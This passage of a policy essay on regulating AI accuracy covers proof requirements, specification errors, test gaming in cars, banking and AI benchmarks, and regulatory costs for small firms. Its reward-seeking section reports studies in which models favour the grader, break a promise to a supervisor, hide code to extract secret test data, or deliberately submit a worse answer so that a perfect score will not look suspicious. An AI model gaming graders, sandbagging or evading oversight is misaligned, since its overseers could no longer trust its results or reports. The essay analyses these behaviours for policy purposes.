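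For a company that already has a large network, adding a backup will usually cost less than building a smaller network that performs as well. But backups suit some tasks better than others. ACAS Xu is itself a last resort, so its backup would have to take over early enough to turn the drone away. A simple controller that could always do this would make the network unnecessary. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a safe backup is declining to answer.

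### Proofs about a single output

Checking one output is much easier than proving something about the model that produced it. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, do the checking. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A person or a model writes the claim in the proof assistant's formal language.
2. A language model writes a proof in the same language.
3. The proof assistant checks that every step follows from the previous ones, and reports any errors.
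4. The model revises the proof until the assistant accepts it.

The people who rely on the proof don't need to understand the language model, because the proof assistant rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. A law that required proof of outputs would therefore give companies little reason to change the model's architecture, since an opaque network could comply as well as an interpretable one.

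Anthropic has used this arrangement on a large scale. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had automated tests that feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

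EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantees cover 239 particular ways of running the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For zlib, compression software in Linux, Claude also proved that the code follows its published technical standard, which was possible because engineers had already written down exactly what the software should do.

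*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division of labour. AI agents built the proofs for parts of a decompression library over 1,595 working sessions. Rocq checked the results, and people kept control of the specifications.

This ability is recent. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* followed models from OpenAI and Anthropic from early 2025 to April 2026 on the same 20 programming tasks. The models passed tests of their code about 75 to 95 percentage points more often than they proved that a reference program was correct. Anthropic's agents had far more time and computing power than a model that answers a benchmark question, so the two results don't conflict. If a legislature had required proofs in 2025, the rule would have been technology-forcing, but by October 2026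 a large developer could have met it for some software without changing its models' architecture.

### Is the checker needed to find the answer?

OpenAI's work on the local smoothing conjecture suggests that a model can find a correct proof without a checker's help, so a requirement of proof may not favour systems that combine the two from the start. This 1991 conjecture is, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so that it is much less focused on average over time. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, reports that OpenAI obtained its model's proof on 18 October 2026 and completed a Lean version the next day. OpenAI therefore had the main new idea, an auxiliary equation, before Lean confirmed that the argument worked.

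The order of events shows that the discovery did not require a finished formal proof. The model may still have used a checker on smaller steps along the way. OpenAI may also have used one in training, since developers can reward a model for every proof that a checker accepts.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the checker can also help with discovery. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* is mainly about a known proof, which dozens of Claude agents translated into Lean in 11 days, writing 13 million lines. But Anthropic adds that writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove new results. Claude uses partial formal proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

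In a larger release on 6 October 2026, OpenAI's model found answers faster than anyone formalised them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results. Of these, 63% were full solutions and 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so at least 78 full solutions lacked one. Four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing result, describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

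A company that can find answers without a checker could comply with a proof requirement by formalising those answers afterwards. For local smoothing, this took a day. If the checker's feedback also improves the model's answers, companies have a reason to use the checker even without a law. The requirement doesn't give them a strong reason to replace the network in either case.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

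As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weakest part of the process. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a proof assistant can't check whether a formal model matches the real program, or whether the specification describes what people want. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but their examples are convincing.

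In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately wrong claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The translator wrote the claim in Lean but added that *x* must be a natural number. No natural number gives 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

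A similar problem arises with software. When researchers asked Claude to write a specification of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers, it essentially reproduced a textbook specification of the method Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technology but notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. A law that only required AI-written software to be formally verified would therefore let the company choose which property to verify. The regulator would have to state that property, or at least approve it.

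Anthropic avoided this problem in its work on Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians had already stated the theorem in Lean's main library, and a program could confirm that its statement matched theirs. Regulators could likewise publish official specifications for tasks with exact rules, such as parts of a tax calculation. A proof would still not cover everything a tax chatbot does. If a customer says she works from home two days a week, the chatbot has to decide which deduction this concerns. It could enter the wrong one and still prove that it added up the figures correctly.

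### The case for hybrids and the case for scaling

Gary Marcus and Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London, argue that large networks need explicit logic whatever the law requires. In his interview with Hoffmann, shortly after the 2024 Nobel Prizes, Marcus traced his view to an experiment he described in 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks could copy some new even numbers but consistently failed on odd ones, which end in 1. Marcus concluded that networks are good at filling gaps between their examples and bad at going beyond them. He said generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning and that large language models had reached diminishing returns.

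Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, describes a more specific alternative in which developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them formally, and build the conclusions back into the network before training it further. They could add these conclusions through the network's architecture or its loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise.

For a rule such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet", a simple version adds this penalty to the loss:

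penalty = max(0, *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the network's probability that it is raining and *b* is its probability that the ground is wet. If the network gives 90% for rain and 60% for wet ground, the penalty is 0.3, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The penalty makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out on new inputs. To guarantee that the network follows the rule, developers would have to build it into the architecture, for example by preventing *b* from falling below *a*.

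Garcez overstates the case when he says, in an article for The Conversation, that this approach should create an AI "that will never hallucinate". If a network wrongly detects rain, it will still follow the rules and conclude that the ground is wet, and no rule can supply a stranger's birthday that is missing from the training data. He also suggests that the system could follow a rule that decisions must not depend on race or gender. A developer can satisfy that rule literally by leaving both out of the data, but an applicant's postcode may still reveal their race. Garcez accepts that the approach is easiest in narrow fields with clear rules, and that general models need more research. He suggests that good design could offer an alternative to regulation, because developers would build the checks into the architecture.

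The opposing case is that developers have made general-purpose networks far better at reasoning through larger models, more training and more computing time per question, without building logic into them. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against Marcus's claim about formal reasoning. As well as settling the local smoothing conjecture, OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Lean confirmed the disproof. 杨 reports that hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true. A system that could only fill gaps between its examples would be unlikely to refute something that so many of its likely sources took for granted.

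OpenAI's earlier 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, so the model produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Most of the others were general proofs, which need the kind of sustained formal argument that Marcus thought language models could not produce.

His forecast of diminishing returns has also proved poor, at least for language models as a whole. He may have been right that more data alone would not be enough, since developers have relied increasingly on other methods. His complaints about reliability have proved more accurate. The strongest models still state falsehoods about obscure facts, and the errors in AI-written specifications fit his account well. When given a false claim or an unusual program, the models tended to specify the familiar version instead. Tolmach and Klaus report that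 this silent correction was worst in the translators that handled correct statements best.

Marcus could reply that the best mathematical systems are hybrids, because they join a network to a symbolic checker. He already counts Claude Code and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as neurosymbolic. The Fermat project gives this reply some support. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept an explicit map of which theorems depended on which. Yet the network was a general-purpose research model, and the map and the checker were outside it. The reply is weaker for local smoothing, because that proof existed in ordinary mathematical language before the Lean version.

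Garcez uses the term more strictly, for systems in which symbolic knowledge shapes the network's architecture or training. He describes extra search when the model answers as only "a step in the direction" of neurosymbolic AI. By that standard, a company that attached Lean to its existing language model would not yet have built a hybrid.

A proof requirement could favour hybrids, in Garcez's stricter sense, if the law demands a property of the model itself and the task is narrow. A lender that had to prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal could build that rule into its model, as developers can already do with boosted trees. This would probably cost less than running a search like Reluplex on an unconstrained network after each update. For the open-ended questions people ask chatbots, there is usually no such property to write down, so a company could not supply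 the proof with either a hybrid or an ordinary network.

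## How do companies pass the test and miss its purpose?

A regulator has to rely on tests when nobody can write down what to prove, and engineers then design for the test. Vinsel's *Designing to the Test* studies how this happened in American car regulation after 1966. It examines how agencies create and enforce standards, and whether companies build those standards into their design procedures and routines. Designing for a test can achieve what the rule is for. Engineers developing catalytic converters had to pass the EPA's driving cycle, and their converters also cleaned the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. But a company can miss the rule's purpose if it finds a design that performs better on the test than in use.

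Suppose a regulator tests melanoma apps on a fixed set of photographs. A dishonest company could program its app to recognise those photographs and send them to a slower, more accurate model that customers never get. Another company could train its app mainly on pictures from the camera the regulator uses, which is legal but does little for people with other phones. Or a company could relabel its app as a diary for keeping track of moles, so that the test no longer applied. Companies have done the equivalent of all three with cars or bank loans, and each calls for a different remedy. (A chatbot can also pass by refusing to answer, which a limit on refusals would prevent.)

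### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with a defeat device, software that turned the emission controls fully on only during official tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The software could recognise the test because the test was always the same. Technicians put the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still, and ran it through a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the schedule is public, any laboratory can repeat the test, but a programmer can also write code to detect it.

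Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the method from the engine software and from documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the engine computer, had created the defeat device and that Volkswagen had then enabled it. The documents call it an "acoustic condition". It worked roughly like this:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they were within a broad normal range, it put the car in test mode.
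2. It then kept track of how long the car had been moving and how far it had gone.
3. It compared the distance with an upper and a lower limit for each official test it had on file. The number of these profiles grew over the years from none to ten.
4. Once the car had strayed outside the limits of every profile, the software switched to the settings for ordinary driving.

Later versions also checked the steering wheel's position for some of the profiles. Nobody steers a car on rollers, so these versions ruled those tests out if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second.

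The software could mistake an ordinary trip for a test without exposing the company, because the car would just run clean for a while. The company risked exposure only if the software mistook a test for an ordinary trip.

Volkswagen had reasons not to run the emissions controls all the time. One kind of catalyst stores nitrogen oxides, and the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clear them, which also produces more soot. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York State alleged that the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal use, when Volkswagen needed it to last 120,000.

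The discovery came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three diesel cars on the road (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the university's team attached portable instruments to the cars and drove them over five routes in California. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers.

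| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | Below the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times | Below the limit |
| C | At or below it, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

On a longer, mostly highway trip of nearly 4,000 km, car B averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, against 0.016 in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues didn't name the manufacturers and warned against drawing conclusions about other cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified A and B as Volkswagens. Car C's results suggest that a diesel could meet the limit in most kinds of driving, so the standard can't simply have been impossible for Volkswagen to meet.

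The EPA and California followed up with their own investigations. In September 2015 they demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company disclosed a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification.

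The instruments existed partly because of an earlier case. In 1998 six makers of heavy diesel engines settled with the US government, which had accused them of using software that let emissions rise at highway speeds. Under the settlements, they hired West Virginia University to propose a mobile system for measuring emissions from trucks on the road, according to a report by the university.

### Penalties, road tests and inspections

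Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion in civil claims. That is about $7,300 for each American car, not counting repairs and buybacks. Even so, if the device saved $350 a car (an invented figure), cheating would have looked profitable to anyone who put the chance of discovery below about 5%. Volkswagen's cars had been on sale for more than six years when the regulators announced their case. General Motors had earlier faced a much smaller penalty, an $11 million fine and a recall, for Cadillacs it sold from 1991 to 1995. Their software changed the fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and official tests took place with it off.

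A regulator can improve its chances of catching cheating by measuring products in real use. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA said it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks. Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, told UC San Diego, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore." *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) explains how systematic vehicle testing can reveal suspicious control strategies. ICCT (2020) adds that measurements from real traffic could uncover hidden software, tampering and unreported defects.

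Europe has gone furthest with road tests. By 2014 a European Commission working group was preparing to add them to the approval process for new cars. ICCT (2014) combined the American measurements with data mostly from members of that group, covering 97 trips by 15 modern diesels. The EU made a road test compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but the EU later cut this to about 1.4 times.

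The road tests seem to have worked. Roadside measurements in European cities show that diesels approved under the new rules emit far less nitrogen oxide than slightly older ones that had passed only in the laboratory. The tests don't account for all of the improvement, because carmakers were also facing lawsuits and cities were restricting older diesels. Manufacturers mostly improved exhaust treatment, especially systems that inject urea, and sold fewer diesels, rather than developing a new kind of diesel engine. The road tests also apply only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car can still pollute more outside them.

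Another remedy is to inspect the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software for the tell-tale time and distance curves, and found a potential defeat device in 406. They also found a cruder, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Reading the code took expertise, but an expert could find the curves in it. An inspector could search a rule list or the filters around a chatbot in the same way. In a large neural network, however, the same behaviour could depend on millions of numbers, with no curve or label to find.

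### Fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road

A company can also shape a product to the test without breaking the law. Under Europe's old fuel consumption test, carmakers could lower their measured consumption without saving owners any fuel. They could fit tyres that rolled easily, pump them up hard, and start with a fully charged battery so that the engine didn't have to recharge it.

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to measure how much more fuel cars use on the road than in the test. Reynaert told the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases that the gap was about 10% in 2004, which he considered normal, and had since grown to about 40%. For 2014 models it averaged more than 50%, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research. Reynaert and Sallee interpret the growth as a response to the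 EU's limits on carbon dioxide, and estimate that about 65% of the apparent gains in fuel economy under those limits were false.

A gap that grows from 10% to 40% can cancel most of an improvement. In this example, the gaps are the ones Reynaert gave and the laboratory figures are invented:

| | Laboratory, litres per 100 km | Gap | Road, litres per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older car | 7.0 | 10% | 7.7 |
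| Newer car | 5.0 | 40% | 7.0 |
| Saving | 2.0 | | 0.7 |

The newer car saves 2 litres on paper and 0.7 on the road, so 65% of the saving is false.

Gaming the test gives car buyers worse information, and some choose a car that burns more fuel than they expected. But gaming costs the manufacturer less than a better engine would, and competition makes it pass on part of the saving as lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the lower prices usually outweigh the bad information, so buyers gain on balance "even when they are fooled by it".

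The climate doesn't benefit, and at $40 per ton of carbon, the difference between the apparent and the real reductions came to $1.2 billion a year across Europe. AI systems also often affect people who didn't buy them. If a company tunes its hiring software to an official test instead of making it more accurate, employers may get it more cheaply, while the applicants it wrongly rejects are harmed.

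The EU responded by phasing in a more demanding laboratory test from 2017 and requiring fuel meters in new cars. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol cars registered in 2021 used about 24% more fuel than the new test indicated, and diesels about 18% more. The gap is smaller than it was under the old test, and the meters let regulators measure it every year. An AI regulator could measure accuracy in a similar way by having experts check a random sample of the answers a system gives to users.

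### Light trucks and risk buckets

Many rules are stricter for some product categories than for others, so a company can comply by moving its product into a category with looser rules. American fuel economy law long set a lower standard for light trucks than for cars. Chrysler gave its PT Cruiser, a small family car, a flat load floor with removable rear seats, so it counted as a light truck.

Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new passenger vehicles in 1980 to about half in 2004. Knittel's *Automobiles on Steroids* found that the average fuel economy of new passenger vehicles rose by less than 6.5% over the same years, while the power of new cars rose by 80%. The looser standard for light trucks can't explain all of their growth, since petrol was cheap and many buyers wanted large vehicles. NHTSA tightened the definition of a light truck for the 2011 model year, which moved many two-wheel-drive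 sport utility vehicles into the car category.

The EU's AI Act also has exemptions that companies could exploit. Annex III lists high-risk uses, but the Act exempts some systems that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare the ground for a human decision. A vendor of hiring software could describe its product as a tool that sorts documents. The Act limits this by treating any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk, which is harder to evade because it depends on what the software does to people rather than how the vendor labels it.

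Banking regulators tried to solve the category problem by making their rule more precise. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Under the first Basel agreement of 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few broad risk groups. A loan to a risky company needed as much capital as a loan to a safe one but earned more interest, so banks had a reason to prefer risky companies. The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own statistical models and required more capital for riskier loans.

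### German banks' own risk models

The new rule gave banks a reason to want low estimates. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies the effect using loan records from Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones chose to use their own models. Regulators approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so between 2008 and 2012 a bank could have some loans whose capital depended on its model and others that still followed the fixed rule. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected how much capital it needed.

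| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital depends on the bank's model | Capital follows the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actually defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate (smaller sample) | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate saved them capital, and slightly overestimated defaults where it didn't. They also charged more interest on the loans they rated safer, which suggests they knew the real risk.

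The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under the model and the other under the fixed rule. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

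Banks also underestimated default rates most on the safest loans, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital under the Basel formula. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. They needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in that group, when the actual default rate implied €6.10. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same company than better-funded banks did. Across all the model-based loans, Behn and colleagues put the missing capital at €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks were required to hold against the unsecured part.

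None of this required fraud, and Behn and colleagues don't allege any. When a portfolio moved to the new system, the banks didn't cut their estimates for existing loans. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. One explanation is that staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, which the models could have used.

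The regulators had examined the models closely. A bank had to show that it had used a model for at least three years, and had to check it against results every year. The approved models were even slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still make all of them look too safe, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

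The obvious remedy is to compare predictions with results, but this requires many cases. A bank with 100 of the safest loans would have no defaults in most years, whether the true rate was 0.06% or 0.53%. Behn and colleagues could see the gap only because they pooled about 60,000 such observations from many banks. To catch the same problem in AI, a regulator would also have to collect error records from many companies.

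Behn and colleagues doubt that adding supervisors or having supervisors build the models would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to that too. They think simpler rules that leave banks less discretion might do better. The latest Basel rules will partly limit that discretion by preventing a bank from using its models to cut its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. But the study didn't test a simpler rule, and the simple rule of 1988 also had loopholes.

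The result matters for the AI Act because Article 15 also lets a company choose its accuracy measures and declare its own expected accuracy. A company has the same reason as the banks to choose favourably, and it can make each choice without lying.

### Leaked questions and special versions

Developers of language models can game a test by accident. They train on text from the web, where the questions and answers of popular benchmarks circulate freely. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *ℓ* of the test questions, its measured error rate is:

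measured error = (1 − *ℓ*) × true error

A model that gets 10% of fresh questions wrong will seem to get only 7% wrong if 30% of the test has leaked.

In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI tested whether leaked questions had inflated models' scores on a public set of school mathematics problems that developers had used for years. They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match the public set. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models scored about the same on both sets. Leaks can therefore distort a score without accounting for most of it.

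The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. China's chatbot rules are weaker, because the provider keeps the question bank that testers draw from and could train on all of it. But a company that failed a secret exam could argue that the rule described the test too loosely, which is why a court sent the air bag rule back to the regulator in 1972. A regulator could publish its method for writing questions and a practice set, keep the live questions secret, and release them once they were no longer in use.

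A company can also submit a special version of its model for testing. On the leaderboard LMArena, people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there. It had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own policies.

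Meta had also tested versions privately, and a team led by Shivalika Singh counted 27 before the release of Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions and normally distributed random error, the top score will be about two standard errors too high on average.

A law could deal with both practices by requiring a company to register each version before the test and report every result. The regulator could then buy access through an ordinary account to check that customers get the version that passed.

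### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Training can also produce a model that games tests, even if nobody at the company intended it. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often assigns the rewards. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

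Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They wrote thousands of fictitious documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred code with double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In another set, the preferences were the other way round. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The measure was:

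gap = share using double quotes when the grader prefers them − share using double quotes when the leadership prefers them

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (For their main results, they converted the shares to log-odds, so that a feature which is already very common or very rare can still register a change.)

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four tests.

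They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more over the leadership, users and EU law. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little.

The clearest example concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

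| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions had no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so the figures don't apply to the product customers used. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader, although such a difference would not easily explain why the effect grew during training.

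A company under an accuracy mandate would have good reason to train its model against something close to the official test. The model could then learn to satisfy the test's grader and pass, while giving worse answers where nobody was checking. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use.

Secret questions may not be enough against such a model. Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its submissions to extract information about the secret tests. They also report that in one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

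To check a neural network for a hidden test mode, auditors would need access to its internals, and the tools for reading them are still crude. Anthropic has used a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, it found signs that the model was taking the grader into account, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Contag and colleagues could learn far more from Volkswagen's curves. An auditor can rule out a hidden test mode in a three-rule list just by reading it, an advantage of interpretable models that accuracy scores don't measure.

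Penalties are also harder to apply. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies because people there had chosen to cheat, but a developer whose model learned to give answers the grader scores highly, accurate or not, may not have chosen to cheat. A law could avoid the question of intent by fining a company whenever its system does much worse in real use than on the official test. The company would then have a reason to look for the gap itself, if the regulator checked enough real answers to find it.

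## Do accuracy rules protect the largest companies?

Much of the cost of checking a system's answers is the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Suppose an accuracy law adds $2 million a year in testing, audits and paperwork (an invented figure). That is 20% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million, and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. The cost could wipe out the small company's profit but would barely affect the large one's. Lyons and Marcus both warn about this advantage for incumbents.

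Studies of cement plants and phone apps suggest that rules can keep new competitors out. But vehicle rules helped Tesla, a newcomer that earned money from its established rivals because its cars already met the standard.

### When a company gains from a rule that costs it money

A large company may welcome a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory, known as raising rivals' costs, in 1983. Suppose the two companies above sell the same $100 subscription. The $2 million comes to 2 cents per subscriber for the large company, which has 100 million subscribers, and $20 per subscriber for the small one, which has 100,000. If the small company closes and the large one can then charge 10 cents more without losing customers, the large company gains $10 million a year, which is more than its $2 million cost.

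A fixed cost doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives a small company no immediate reason to raise its price. Large companies therefore gain mainly when rivals close or never start. A cost that grows with use, such as running a second model to check every answer, falls more evenly on large and small companies, although large ones may still pay less for computing.

Established companies can also have an advantage in getting test data. A melanoma test can require photographs of 300 confirmed cases. A company that already supplies hospitals may be able to get them from its customers, while a newcomer would have to buy them or recruit patients.

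Companies that help write the standards can favour measures on which their own products do well. One of the invented melanoma detectors scored best on balanced accuracy and another on recall, so their makers would argue for different metrics. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that just over half of the 143 members it identified on the European committee for AI standards came from companies or consultancies. A large company can pay someone to attend such meetings for years, which a start-up with ten employees can't easily do.

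### Cement plants after 1990

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) measured how an environmental law affected competition among American makers of Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete. Cement is expensive to transport, so most plants sell locally, and the median regional market has four producers.

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require an operating permit for plants that emitted significant pollution, which the industry expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. Anyone who built a new plant also had to pay about another $5 million to $10 million for environmental studies and certification. The EPA took 12 years to finalise its requirements for the newly regulated pollutants, so the amendments hardly changed the cost of making cement during the period Ryan studied, but they did make it more expensive to enter the market.

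Ryan's data include 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards. To estimate the effect on profits and prices, he built a model in which companies decide whether to enter, expand or leave based on what they expect their rivals to do. He then estimated the costs that best explained their actual decisions. The average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, while most other costs showed no clear change.

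Ryan then simulated a typical market with two established producers and two potential entrants, first with the old entry cost and then with the new one. Profits and consumer benefits are totals over many years, discounted to present value. The changes are averages over repeated estimates, so they don't exactly match the differences between the columns.

| Result of the simulation | Old entry cost | New entry cost | Average change |
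|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with four producers, out of 200 | 132 | 78 | −50 |
| Price per ton | $66.82 | $68.36 | +$1.44 |
| Largest producer's profit | $549 million | $580 million | +$33 million |
| Benefit to cement buyers | $2,282 million | $2,209 million | −$63 million |

The largest producer gained about 6%, and it would still be better off if its own permit cost $10 million. An engineer who added up only the cost of permits would have concluded that the law hurt that producer. Established producers gained at the expense of their customers and companies that might have entered the market. When Ryan simulated a market with no producers at the start, the higher entry cost reduced profits because every company had to pay it.

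These estimates are uncertain. The 95% range for the largest producer's gain runs from about −$5 million to +$71 million. The estimated rise in entry costs, about $40 million, is at least four times what the industry thought certification would cost, so it may include the effects of other changes in the 1990s. The amendments applied to the whole country at once, so Ryan had no unregulated plants to compare with regulated ones. He also left out the benefits of cleaner air, so his results don't show that the law did more harm than good.

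### Apps and website suppliers after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for AI because it regulates software. It restricts how companies use personal data, and companies that break it can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is more.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed.

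The departures matter less than their number suggests. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*, Waldfogel, a co-author of the study, explains that the apps that left had few users. He is more worried about the apps that developers never launched. Developers can't predict which apps will become popular, so a fall in entry removes future successes along with failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as entry overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the fall in entry would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about 32%.

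That last figure depends heavily on their economic model. The law also applied to developers anywhere in the world if they had European users, so unaffected apps were hard to find for comparison. In August of the same year, Google began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android, which may explain some of the fall. A fall in the number of apps also doesn't by itself show that large developers gained.

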